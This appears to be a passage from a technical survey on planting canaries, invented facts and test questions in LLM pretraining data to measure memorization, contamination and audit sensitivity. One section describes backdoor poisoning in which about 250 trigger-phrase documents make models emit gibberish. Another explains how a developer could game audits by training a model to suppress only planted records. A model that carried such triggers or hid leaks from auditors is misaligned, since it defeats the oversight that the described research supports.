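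Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the comparison in pretraining. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments in that single run, changing 1.8% of the data in total. For this comparison, they added conversations ending in rare tokens, tokens to which a similar model assigned low probability, or random tokens. As in fine-tuning, rare tokens leaked most, followed by low-probability tokens and then random ones. Rare tokens gave some signal even when each conversation appeared once or four times, while the others needed 16 copies.

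The doses are hard to compare because all 4,000 conversations in a rare-token group ended in the same rare token. Even when each conversation appeared only once, the model trained on that token thousands of times.

### Noise added to token embeddings

Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested Gaussian watermarks, which are canaries made of random noise instead of text. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researcher draws noise w from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, saves it, and adds it to the embeddings of chosen training texts.

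After training, the researcher computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the original embeddings. This is the direction in which a small change to the embeddings would raise the loss fastest. The test statistic measures how well g lines up with the saved noise:

x = (g · w) / (σ × ‖g‖)

If the model never trained with that noise, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false positive rate of 1%. Training with the noise raises the mean. With a mean of 1, the test finds about 9% of the watermarked texts, and with a mean of 3, it finds about 75%.

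In a comparison of items that appeared only once, Gaussian watermarks were the easiest to detect, followed by rare tokens. The model's loss on plain conversations gave no useful signal. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the rare tokens were in added dialogues, while the noise was added to randomly selected training texts. An auditor needs only the model's probabilities to look for a rare token, but needs gradients and the saved noise to test for a watermark.

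Gaussian watermarks help a developer test whether a single exposure leaves any trace. But they can't show whether a text would survive filtering, because the developer adds the noise during training, or whether the model has learned a fact, because the noise doesn't contain one.

### Real passages

Planted passages measure whether a model can reproduce prose such as a copyrighted book. For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues planted 1,000-character excerpts from old books and from Wikipedia articles written after the main corpus was complete. They measured the loss on each passage, then prompted the model with the passage's first 50 tokens and compared the continuation with the original. For Wikipedia passages, the larger of their models trained on 100 billion tokens showed a clear difference in loss at four copies, which an audit based on reproduction alone would have missed because word-for-word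 reproduction appeared only at 16.

A single exposure leaves only a weak trace in the loss. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, trained a small Pythia model further on several sets of 500 texts, including Wikipedia texts, mixed with other data. Loss separated the Wikipedia texts from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.71 when there were 500 million tokens of other data, and 0.55 when there were 5 billion.

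Some passages are easier to predict than others, but comparing two versions of the same passage removes much of this difference. Shetty and colleagues had a language model write ten paraphrases of a text, then published one that was about as predictable as the original and kept the original private. They tested whether the suspect model favoured the published version, by assigning it a higher probability relative to the original, more than a reference model that had not been trained on it did. This worked far better than ordinary scores, but it can only judge a whole set of documents, not each one. Wei and colleagues used a simpler method, planting one sentence at random from each pair with the same meaning and checking which of the two the model rated more probable. A model that had learned nothing from the planted sentences should rate them more probable about half the time.

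### Biographies and test questions

An invented biography lets a researcher test several facts separately. The biographies in Hubble follow a template with a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and identification number. Wei and colleagues asked the model to complete a missing detail or choose it from a list, and varied how much of the biography the prompt included. For biographies planted 16 times, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right when the prompt included most of the biography, but did much worse when it gave only the name.

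A model can guess some planted details without having trained on them. Wei and colleagues chose each person's birthplace to match their nationality, so a model can often infer that someone born in Phoenix is American. Random identification numbers avoid this problem. The models also memorized occupations, emails and identification numbers differently from other details, so an average score across all details can hide large differences.

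A model trained on identical copies may also memorize the wording more than it learns the fact. Wei and colleagues trained another model on reworded versions of the biographies. At high doses, this model was more accurate than the one trained on exact copies when questions gave only the person's name.

Researchers can plant test questions to measure how much leaked answers inflate a benchmark score. They compare accuracy on planted and held-out questions, but the result can depend on the question format. Wei and colleagues planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, either as completed sentences or as multiple-choice questions. When tested in the other format, the models did worse on planted questions than on held-out ones, so an auditor who tried only that format would have missed the leak.

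### Invented facts in varied prose

Cui and colleagues wanted planted text that a filter would find hard to tell from ordinary writing. They invented the Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish made with pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different documents about it. To see whether a model has learned the facts, they compare its loss on the true statement with its loss on 1,000 altered ones, such as a statement that the pie comes from France:

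z = (loss on the true statement − average loss on the altered ones) / standard deviation of the altered ones

A z below −1.7 corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 5%. The altered statements provide an imperfect blank within the same model. A model may assign a higher probability to "Argentina" than to "Luxembourg" just because "Argentina" is the more common word. Drawing the country at random balances out this bias only over many invented items, whereas testing a paired clean model would measure it directly.

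To test the design, Cui and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on 100 million tokens, varying one factor at a time:

- **Number and length.** Documents of every length they tried gave a significant result once there were at least 256 of them, which was still less than 0.1% of the data. Longer documents reached significance with fewer.
- **Number of facts.** Pies with more independent attributes gave stronger results. Part of this may come from the test itself. If a model learns four similar facts no better than it would learn one, combining them still roughly doubles z, because random differences partly cancel out.
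- **Placement.** Separate documents and sentences inserted into existing documents gave similar results.
- **Wording.** Identical copies gave the strongest signal and documents in different styles the weakest. The gap shrank as the number of documents grew.
- **Subject.** Food, clothing, artworks and buildings gave quite different results at low doses, but all were strongly significant at high ones.

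They then tried to filter out 25 planted documents from a corpus of 10 million tokens. One filter deletes passages of 50 tokens that occur more than once. It removed about half of a set of identical English passages but none of the pie documents, which shared no phrase longer than "The Heritage Pie is a". Another filter removes documents that are more than 80% similar to another, and no two pie documents were more than 48% similar. Random strings also passed both filters because they were so short, but only the invented facts passed the third filter, which is based on repetition and predictability.

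This is encouraging, but the test was small. Its 25 pie documents matched the density of the 256 in the larger corpus, but they form only 300 pairs that a filter could flag as too similar, compared with more than 32,000 for the 256. A developer who knows the name can also search for "Heritage Pie".

The facts also survived some later training. Cui and colleagues trained two existing models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on another 100 million tokens that included 1,000 pie documents. The z scores were −5.7 and −5.2 before the models were fine-tuned on trivia questions, and −4.6 and −4.8 afterward. The fine-tuned models correctly answered 77% and 69% of questions about the pie. Testers can ask such questions even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. However, developers usually fine-tune a chatbot on much more than trivia questions, so the experiment doesn't show that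 planted facts survive full post-training.

### What every item needs

The rest of the corpus must not contain the item. Wei and colleagues searched the Hubble corpus and removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with planted texts. Short test questions matched too many unrelated documents, so they dropped those questions instead of the documents. Liu and colleagues found that searching for exact copies isn't enough. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 memorized sequences, the new model still completed 74% of them. Licence notices and other standard text were common among the sequences they had found.

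A model can even learn a string that appears nowhere in its training data. In *Radioactive Secrets*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues taught a model a secret answer to a secret prompt by optimizing other texts, which made up less than 0.005% of the training data. This took deliberate effort, but it shows why testing a clean model gives better evidence than searching the training data. Researchers should also invent new items for each project, because published ones, such as the Heritage Pie, may appear in future web corpora.

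Planted and held-out items must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels before training would make no systematic difference. Random assignment achieves this, but the groups must be large enough for chance differences to even out. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted benchmark questions early in training and tested for an effect at the end. They found an effect for questions with four copies and for questions with 144, but not for questions with intermediate numbers of copies. More copies should not have less effect, so they suspect that the groups differed from the start.

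A computer should be able to score the answer without judgement. Losses, exact numbers and choices from a fixed list all allow this. If a person or another model has to decide whether an explanation is good enough, the grader's mistakes become part of the measurement.

Finally, the item must be harmless if someone extracts it. This rules out real people's private details and some false information, such as an invented dose for a real medicine, which could hurt a user who believed it. Cui and colleagues left medicine and weapons out of the subjects they sampled, and found no harmful content in the 200 documents they checked.

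### An illustrative hazard proxy

Nobody should plant working instructions for a weapon to test a safeguard. Existing question sets such as WMDP, which covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, don't solve the dosing problem, because nobody recorded how much of that knowledge was in a model's training data. Developers could record the dose of a hazard proxy when they plant it. The following design is an illustration, and nobody has trained a model on it.

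1. **Invent the organisms.** The researcher makes up 200 freshwater algae, each with an invented pigment. One might be called *Dorvella quinta*. For each alga, a computer draws a pigment colour, the temperature at which the pigment fades, and the salt concentration at which the cells release it. Every property has ten equally likely values, so the name gives no clue to them.

2. **Add a procedure.** To collect the pigment, a person cools the water, adds table salt, stirs, switches on a red lamp and strains the water through a cloth. Straining always comes last, as common sense suggests, and the computer draws one of the 24 possible orders for the other steps. A model that knows nothing has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the order. Since the algae don't exist, anyone who follows the instructions just gets cold, salty water.

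3. **Connect it to real science.** The documents explain correctly that real algae contain pigments and that salt draws water out of cells. Real hazardous knowledge is also mixed with ordinary science, and an unlearning method might damage that science or leave enough of it for a model to work out what it lost. The drawback is that real science makes some answers easier to guess.

4. **Write the questions.** Suppose *Dorvella quinta* releases its pigment at 6 grams of salt per litre. A recall question asks for that concentration in the words of the documents. A paraphrase question might ask how salty the water must be before the colour leaves the cells. For a question that combines facts, a separate document says that people grow this alga in a 40-litre basin, and the question asks how much salt a full basin needs. The answer is 240 grams, which no document states.

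5. **Test the questions on a clean model.** If it does better than chance on a question about these algae, the researcher rewrites or drops the question for the whole pool. Some models may also fail the basin question because they can't multiply. To check this, the researcher asks it again with both facts in the prompt.

6. **Draw the lots.** Half of the algae become planted items and half become held-out items. A language model writes textbook entries, laboratory notes and forum posts about the planted ones, and the researcher searches these for accidental answers to the combination questions. The results of Cui and colleagues suggest that such varied writing will need more documents than exact copies would.

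The researcher should also ask some questions in reverse, such as giving the properties and asking which of ten algae fits. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues planted chats that never listed the speakers' personal traits. When given a username and ten possible descriptions, the models did little better than chance. When given a description and ten usernames, the larger model chose correctly in up to 34% of cases for chats planted in 64 copies. Testing only the first direction would have suggested that the models had connected almost nothing.

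A safety filter that looks for words about weapons would not flag the planted text about algae, so this text can't be used to test such a filter. It can be used to test whether an audit finds connected technical knowledge at a known dose, but the result might not hold for real hazards.

None of the published suites examined here planted a proxy for dangerous technical knowledge in pretraining. Hubble covers copyright, privacy and test questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted invented facts, including some about a government on Mars, and texts that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. The search did not cover every suite, so another may include such a proxy.

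## Setting the doses and inserting them

After assembling the items, a researcher must decide how many copies of each to plant and where in the training data to put them. Wei and colleagues document both decisions in detail for the Hubble suite of eight main models. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens, and trained each of the four combinations once with planted texts and once without.

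### The Hubble procedure

The base corpus was DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages whose creators had already removed duplicates. Wei and colleagues first deleted the pages that overlapped with their items.

For items of up to 40 tokens, Hubble searched for the whole item. For longer ones, it searched for stretches half as long as the item, starting at every quarter of its length. For a 200-token passage, these are tokens 1–100, 51–150 and 101–200. The search finds any web page that shares at least 149 consecutive tokens with the passage, and misses any that shares fewer than 100. "Zero copies" in Hubble therefore means that the corpus has no long exact match, though it may still have short quotations and rewordings. Both models in each pair trained on the cleaned corpus, so the deletions can't explain any difference between them.

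Next, they randomly assigned each item a dose of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. In smaller datasets, they used only 0, 1, 16 and 256.

Training software usually joins documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length (2,048 tokens in Hubble). To plant a copy, Wei and colleagues picked a sequence at random, chose a gap between two documents in it, and put the copy there with markers on both sides. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the copy. The copies displaced some of the original text, but the planted model still trained on nearly the same text as the clean one, in the same order.

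No sequence received more than one planted item. If a sequence contained two copies of the same text, the model could predict the second copy from the first and might learn little from the second.

The planted copies always stayed whole, unlike some ordinary web pages. The software cuts a web page in two when the page runs past the end of a sequence, which would happen to a 200-token page about one time in ten. A real private record with 16 copies in the corpus might therefore have slightly less effect than a planted record with 16 copies.

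The planted copies total 79.9 million tokens in 818,000 sequences, or about 98 tokens per copy. They make up 0.08% of the tokens in the shorter runs and 0.016% in the longer ones, but they appear in 1.67% and 0.34% of the sequences. The shorter runs had about 48,000 weight updates, each after a batch of 1,024 sequences that contained 17 planted copies on average. A text with the top dose of 256 copies came up about once every 190 batches in the shorter runs and once every 930 in the longer ones, where the same number of copies had less effect.

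The models were trained on A100 GPUs, and the whole project took about 200,000 GPU hours. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 GPU hours. The 8-billion-parameter model took 7,620, or about five days on 64 GPUs. If training time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the four clean models took about 52,000 GPU hours, or a quarter of the total.

### Spacing the doses

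Before planting anything, a researcher usually doesn't know whether a test will start to work at two copies or at 200. Doses that rise by a constant factor cover this range with few levels. With steps of 50 copies (1, 51, 101, 151...), most levels would probably lie where the test already finds everything, and the researcher couldn't tell whether it starts to work at two copies or at 40. Wei and colleagues chose their range after it produced memorization of varying strength in a trial with 1-billion-parameter models.

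Such wide spacing locates the detection limit only roughly. If a test fails at 4 copies and succeeds at 16, the limit could be anywhere in between, and narrowing it down requires another training run with doses such as 6, 8 and 11.

High doses also account for most of the planted tokens. Suppose a researcher has 600 items of 200 tokens each and assigns 100 items to each of the six dose levels.

| Copies per item | Items | Copies inserted | Tokens inserted | Share of planted tokens |
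|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 80,000 | 1.2% |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 320,000 | 4.7% |
| 64 | 100 | 6,400 | 1,280,000 | 18.8% |
| 256 | 100 | 25,600 | 5,120,000 | 75.1% |
| Total | 600 | 34,100 | 6,820,000 | |

The doses total 6.8 million tokens, only 0.007% of a 100-billion-token corpus, but three quarters of those tokens go to the top level.

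To see how much 100 items can tell, suppose that the test finds a share p of the n items at some level. The standard error of this share is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05, or five percentage points. A measured detection rate of 50% is then compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error would take 400 items.

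At 256 copies, the test will probably find nearly every item, and the standard error shrinks as p approaches 1. If p is 0.95, the standard error is about two points with 100 items and only about four with 25. Cutting the top level to 25 items would reduce the total from 34,100 insertions to 14,900. If the test found all 25, the researcher could still say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 89%. Wei and colleagues gave few items the top dose for this reason, arguing that a model's predictions on strongly memorized text vary little, so a small group is enough.

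The zero level needs the most items because the researcher uses it to set the threshold for every other level. Suppose the researcher wants a false positive rate of 5% and sets the threshold so that five of the 100 held-out items exceed it. By chance, the true false positive rate could easily be 2% or 9%. If it is above 5%, the test will look too sensitive at every dose, and the researcher won't discover the mistake by adding items at the other levels. At a target rate of 1%, the threshold would depend on a single held-out item.

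Held-out items also add nothing to the training data, so they only have to be written and scored. Wei and colleagues held out about 28 items for every one they planted 256 times, the top dose. For each item at the top dose, they planted about ten items once, ten four times, five 16 times and two 64 times. With 100 items at the top dose, these ratios give 2,800 held-out items and 51,400 insertions. Using 1,000 items at every level, including the held-out level, would take 341,000 insertions and provide only about a third as many held-out items.

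### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk saved money by putting all ten of their experiments into one training run. The run took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or about 2,900 GPU hours, which would be a lot of compute for one canary experiment. The approach works only if the experiments don't interfere with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for interference and found no sign of it.

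They retrained a model from the OLMo 2 family, whose developers publish the training data and code, with their experiments added. They then compared it with the original. Starting from a public run could save other researchers much of the cost of training a paired clean model, as long as they can reproduce the run closely.

Their contamination experiment has doses similar to Hubble's. They held out 10,000 benchmark questions and planted 8,000 others four times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times, and another 2,000 questions 144 times. Again, the held-out group is the largest, and the highest doses have the fewest items.

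### Adjusting the dose during training

Testing an unlearning method requires a model that has learned the planted facts, and a fixed dose might be too low to teach them. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried adjusting the dose during training. They took four texts about invented things and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. They also wrote four questions per text as a knowledge probe, which measures the probability that the model being trained assigns to the correct answers.

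The target for the probe rose in a straight line from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end:

target at step s = 0.08 × s / (total number of steps)

Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm compared the probe with the current target. It doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps if the probe was more than 5% below the target, and halved the number if the probe was more than 5% above. This caused sudden jumps in the dose, so the researchers limited each change to 256 texts after step 19,000 and to 64 after step 59,000.

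For example, the target halfway through the 100,000 steps is 0.04. If the last interval contained 400 paraphrases and the probe reads 0.03, doubling would give 800, but the limit on changes allows only 656. If the probe reads 0.05 instead, the next interval contains 200.

The probe noisily followed the rising target and ended at 0.05, well short of 0.08. The model answered 25% of the questions about the texts correctly. The algorithm had inserted 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk suggest that the model needed roughly 0.003% per text to learn the facts robustly. This estimate is very rough because it comes from four texts, a dose that kept changing, and paraphrases that may teach less than natural writing.

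This method can produce a model that knows certain facts, but it is a poor way to measure a dose-response curve because the algorithm adds more copies when the model is learning badly, which makes the dose depend on the response. If each fact had its own controller, the hardest facts would end up with the most copies, and more copies might wrongly appear to lead to less knowledge. Medical studies have the same problem when doctors raise the doses of patients who aren't improving. To estimate the effect of dose, a researcher still needs to assign doses at random.

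### What planting does to the model

A developer will want to know whether planted texts make the model worse. Bordt and Pawelczyk changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of their training data. The model trained with these changes answered 55.15% of 10,000 held-out benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the model trained without them. This difference of 36 questions could easily be due to chance, although a true loss of one percentage point would also fit the data. The average loss on other text was nearly the same, at 2.6100 with the changes and 2.6088 without.

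They also retrained the clean model for ten steps with its data in a different order. Over those steps, the reordering seemed to change the training loss more than the experiments did.

Although planted data made up 1.8% of the training data, most of it (about 2.6 billion of 3.7 billion tokens) was ordinary text similar to the rest of the corpus. The remainder, about 0.55% of the training data, was either unusual material, such as canaries and watermarked text, or text from other sources, such as test questions and invented facts.

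In Hubble, Wei and colleagues found no general decline in performance. For the 1-billion-parameter models, most scores for the clean and planted versions were within a point or two. The largest gaps were on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. After training on 100 billion tokens, the planted model scored 38% and the clean model 43%, but after 500 billion the planted model was ahead, 45% to 41%, so the gaps look like noise. Wei and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which performance could fall significantly when repeated data made up more than 3% of the corpus. Hubble's planted texts made up less than 0.1%.

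These models are small by current standards, so the results don't prove that planting is harmless in much larger ones. But the planted share would be smaller in a larger corpus. The 6.8 million planted tokens in the example would make up less than one part in two million of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

### Keeping the list of planted items

Hubble is public, so anyone can look up which texts were planted in it and how many times each appears. A company that plants texts in a commercial model has to decide who may see the list. A developer who knows the list can distort the results, and the direction depends on the texts' purpose.

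If auditors use planted records to estimate how much a model leaks, the developer looks better when the model doesn't reproduce them. It could train the finished model to refuse to complete those particular records while still leaking real ones. If auditors instead use the planted records to show that their test is sensitive, the developer looks better when the records are easy to find. It could choose very memorable strings and insert them near the end of training, when they leave a stronger trace. Finding no real records would then seem more reassuring than it should.

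If engineers adjust a privacy filter until it blocks every planted record, they may accidentally produce a filter that works well only on those records.

Someone at the company has to handle the planted texts to insert them, but the teams that later fine-tune the model and build its filters don't need to know what they are. An outside organisation could hold the full pool of texts, choose at random which ones to insert, and give the developer only those. The developer would then not know the held-out texts, so it could not change the model's behaviour on them to influence the comparison.

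A new NIST testing programme is a partial precedent for such an arrangement. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) offers to act as a neutral third party that tests models on data it keeps private, so that developers can't train on it. The programme is voluntary and started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. It covers only test data, but a body that can keep test questions secret could probably keep a list of planted texts secret too.

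A developer that keeps its own list could publish a cryptographic hash of it before training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can change the file without changing the code. When the developer later hands over the list, an auditor recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, the developer did not rewrite the list after seeing the results. Publishing a separate hash for each item would let the developer disclose half of the list and keep the rest for a later audit. Each entry should include a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short item and check the guess against its hash. The hashes don't prove that the developer trained on the items, so an auditor would also need access to the training data or a trustworthy record of it.

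### When to tell the auditors

Disclosing the list before training gives auditors time to comment on the design, but it also leaves more time for the items to leak onto the web and into later corpora. This risk is another reason to draw new items for each model.

After training, the auditor needs the held-out items as well as the planted ones to measure false alarms. The developer or outside organisation could first send both groups mixed together and unlabelled. The auditor would then score every item and commit to the scores before receiving the doses, so it couldn't adjust the test to find the planted items.

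Wei and colleagues, who propose a way to correct contaminated benchmark scores, note that planting requires the developer's cooperation. They see releasing the planted data as a compromise between giving auditors full access and only letting them send questions to the model, which they consider too little access for a rigorous audit. Some purposes require only a few planted items; in their simulations, ten questions were enough to calibrate a simple predictor of whether a question had leaked.

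The developer can't change the list of planted items once training ends. If a new benchmark comes out a month later, auditors have to rely on the items already in the corpus and check whether a calibration on one kind of text works for another. This is a reason to plant several kinds of text from the start.

### Copies that disappear before training

A company's data pipeline may remove planted texts without anyone noticing. Web corpora contain many duplicates, and developers routinely delete them. Suppose a developer adds the 34,100 copies from the earlier example to the raw data, and a later step keeps only one copy of each document. Only 500 copies remain, so every planted item has a dose of one. The researcher, who still believes the doses range from 1 to 256, will find that the signal does not rise with dose. The researcher would naturally conclude that the test doesn't work, although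 it might have easily detected items with 16 copies.

Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting their copies after duplicate removal, directly into the token sequences for training. This gives accurate doses but doesn't show whether the pipeline would have removed a real private record. To get accurate doses and also test the pipeline, a developer could plant one group of items in the raw data and another just before training. If the developer adds 1,600 copies to the raw data and finds 400 of them in the final data, the recovery is 25%. The group planted just before training shows how the model responds to a known dose.

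Doses can also change during training. The developer might use some parts of the corpus twice, stop the run early, or skip batches after a technical failure. If training ends at 80% of the planned tokens, a text with four evenly spaced copies may have appeared only three times. The developer should therefore save a record of the batches the model trained on and determine the dose by counting the copies in them.

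### The price of a paired clean model

Planting adds almost no computing cost because the planted tokens replace other tokens. The expensive part is training a second model without them. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Hubble's larger model on 100 billion tokens, this gives about 5 × 10²¹ operations. A model with 400 billion parameters, for example, trained on the 15 trillion tokens that Wei and colleagues give for Llama 3, would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 7,200 times as many. With the same chips and efficiency as Hubble, this would take 55 million GPU hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the clean model would cost about $110 million. Newer chips would lower the cost per operation, but the largest current models probably also need more operations.

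Few developers would spend this much just to check an audit. They could omit the clean model and compare planted with held-out items within a single model. Random assignment makes this comparison valid for many purposes. They could also train a pair of much smaller models, for example to identify questions a model can answer by guessing. A larger model may guess better, so some of these questions might need another check.

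The developer can also branch off near the end of training, saving the model at 98% of the run and then completing the last 2% twice, once with planted texts and once without. In the example, the extra branch costs about $2.2 million. Bordt and Pawelczyk used short continuations of this kind to check whether their experiments interfered with one another. Comparing the two resulting models is valid for texts that appear late in training, but models tend to retain late texts better than early ones. Using the comparison to judge a text from the middle of the run could therefore make an audit look more sensitive than it is.

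### What standards bodies recommend

Planting has not become standard practice. In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models on benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and requested comments by the end of March. The announcement does not mention planted data.

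NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, built on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In its advice on choosing benchmarks, the network warns that a model may score higher on questions from its training data, and recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. This helps prevent contamination, but it can't show how well a test detects contamination that has already happened. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and usually can't add anything to a company's training data.

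European rules may give developers a reason to plant data. According to NAAIMES, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, which roughly means that the result is sound for the test as it was run and isn't due to a flaw such as leaked questions. A developer whose contamination test finds planted questions at known doses has better grounds for saying that leaked questions did not produce a high score. Wei and colleagues mention stricter EU requirements as one reason Apertus's developers planted canaries. They call for more research on planting and think it may eventually become best practice if its benefits prove to outweigh its drawbacks.

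## How the rest of training changes the response

Sixteen copies of a passage can leave a clear trace in one model and almost none in another. The models may differ in size, other training data, or training method. Chemists would call this a matrix effect, a change in the signal caused by what surrounds the target. This effect matters most to a developer who wants to measure a dose-response curve on a model that is cheap to train and apply it to an expensive one.

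### Corpus size

Wei and colleagues planted the same texts, with the same numbers of copies, in training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The longer run had about five times as many weight updates between copies. On nearly every test, additional copies increased the 8-billion-parameter model's memorization less in the longer run. They call this dilution and recommend it to developers as a way to protect sensitive data.

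The number of copies is therefore an incomplete unit of dose. The obvious alternative is the share of the corpus, by which 16 copies in 100 billion tokens equal 80 copies in 500 billion. But Hubble's result doesn't show that share is the right unit either, because the dose a model needs could grow more slowly than the corpus. One way to write this is

effective dose = copies × (reference corpus size / actual corpus size)^γ

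Only the number of copies matters if γ is 0, and only their share of the corpus matters if γ is 1. A researcher with curves from two corpus sizes can estimate γ from how far the curve moves sideways. In an invented example, 36 copies in 500 billion tokens give the same signal as 16 copies in 100 billion. The larger corpus has 5 times as many tokens and needs 2.25 times as many copies, so γ = log 2.25 / log 5, or about 0.5. The value of γ could well differ between kinds of text.

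Recall depends on both share and batch size. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the data came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and included groups of 500 passages that each appeared between 1 and 128 times. To measure recall, they gave the model the start of a passage and scored its continuation with Rouge-L, the fraction of the original's tokens that the output reproduces in the right order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18 because they share common words.

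In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model was trained with several batch sizes, while the total number of tokens and the share of planted text stayed the same. Raising the batch size from about 0.5 million to 2 million tokens reduced the number of updates from 170,000 to 42,500 and raised Rouge-L by up to 0.15 for frequently repeated passages. The model with the largest batch was also worse at predicting ordinary text, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a researcher should record the batch size and the number of updates along with the number of copies and tokens.

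### When 250 documents are enough

Work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants texts to make a model misbehave, seems to contradict dilution. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and a successfully poisoned model produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

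In the formula above, this corresponds to a γ near 0. A developer who found that 250 documents poison the smallest model, and assumed that the effect depends on their share of the training data, would expect the largest model to need more than 5,000 and so underestimate the risk by a factor of 20.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different things. Larger models learn from fewer copies, and Souly and colleagues mostly increased the model and the corpus together, so the two effects could have partly cancelled out. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because they also trained some of the smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text and did not find that the planted documents' share of the corpus mattered. They also tested only doses of 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could not have detected a rise in the number required from 110 to 240.

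Hubble's highest dose, 256 copies, is nearly the same number. At that dose, the loss separates planted from held-out texts almost perfectly even after 500 billion tokens, so this test cannot detect dilution. Dilution is visible at lower doses, where the separation is less complete.

A trigger might also really resist dilution better than a passage does. All 250 documents teach one simple rule, and the trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so later text seldom trains the model to respond to it differently. A passage consists of ordinary words that also appear in millions of other contexts. The tests also differ, because many different outputs count as gibberish, while reproducing a passage requires a long run of correct tokens. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 0.99, it completes 100 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time. Slightly weakening the memory can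 therefore prevent word-for-word recall but leave a triggered behaviour intact. These explanations are plausible, but separating them would take an experiment that plants triggers and passages in the same runs, at the same doses.

Until someone does this, a developer should use the number of copies as the dose for triggered behaviour. For passages, it is safest to report both the number of copies and the size of the corpus.

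### Model size

Larger models memorize more from the same dose. Wei and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the loss separates planted from held-out items in both of their models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Test questions, 1B | Test questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
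| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smaller model needed about four times as many copies to give the same signal for passages and biographies, and even more for test questions. A single correction factor would therefore be wrong for at least one kind of item, even between two models trained on the same data.

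Xu and colleagues found a similar trend in word-for-word recall, which became substantial at about 64 copies in their 1-billion-parameter model, 32 in the 3-billion one and 16 in the 8-billion one. At 128 copies, the largest model could reproduce 8,000 tokens perfectly from a 50-token prompt for 248 of 500 passages. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might memorize a passage after two or three exposures. Extending their three results as a power law gives about four, but both figures are guesses because such a model is far larger than any they tested.

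The shape of the network has a smaller effect. Wei and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, adjusting the width to keep each model at about 1.2 billion parameters. The deeper models memorized slightly more.

### Order and later training

To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Each model received all the planted copies within one half or one quarter of the run. Their tests found no memorization at the end of training in the model that received the copies only in the first quarter. The model that received them only in the last quarter memorized more than the one that received them throughout.

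Saved versions of the models from different points in training show that memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the model was seeing the copies, peaked after the last one, and then decayed. The late copies left the strongest trace, even though the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by the start of the last quarter of training. The lower rate also meant that the model changed less afterwards.

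Bordt and Pawelczyk saw the same tendency in their run, where watermarks were easier to detect if they appeared later in training. They also tracked individual batches of ordinary text and found that the model's predictions on a batch improved sharply right after it trained on that batch, but much of the improvement then faded.

Fine-tuning after pretraining can weaken a trace further, as it did with Cui and colleagues' Heritage Pie. A researcher who calibrates a test on a pretrained model should therefore repeat it on the released chatbot.

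### Wording and the training objective

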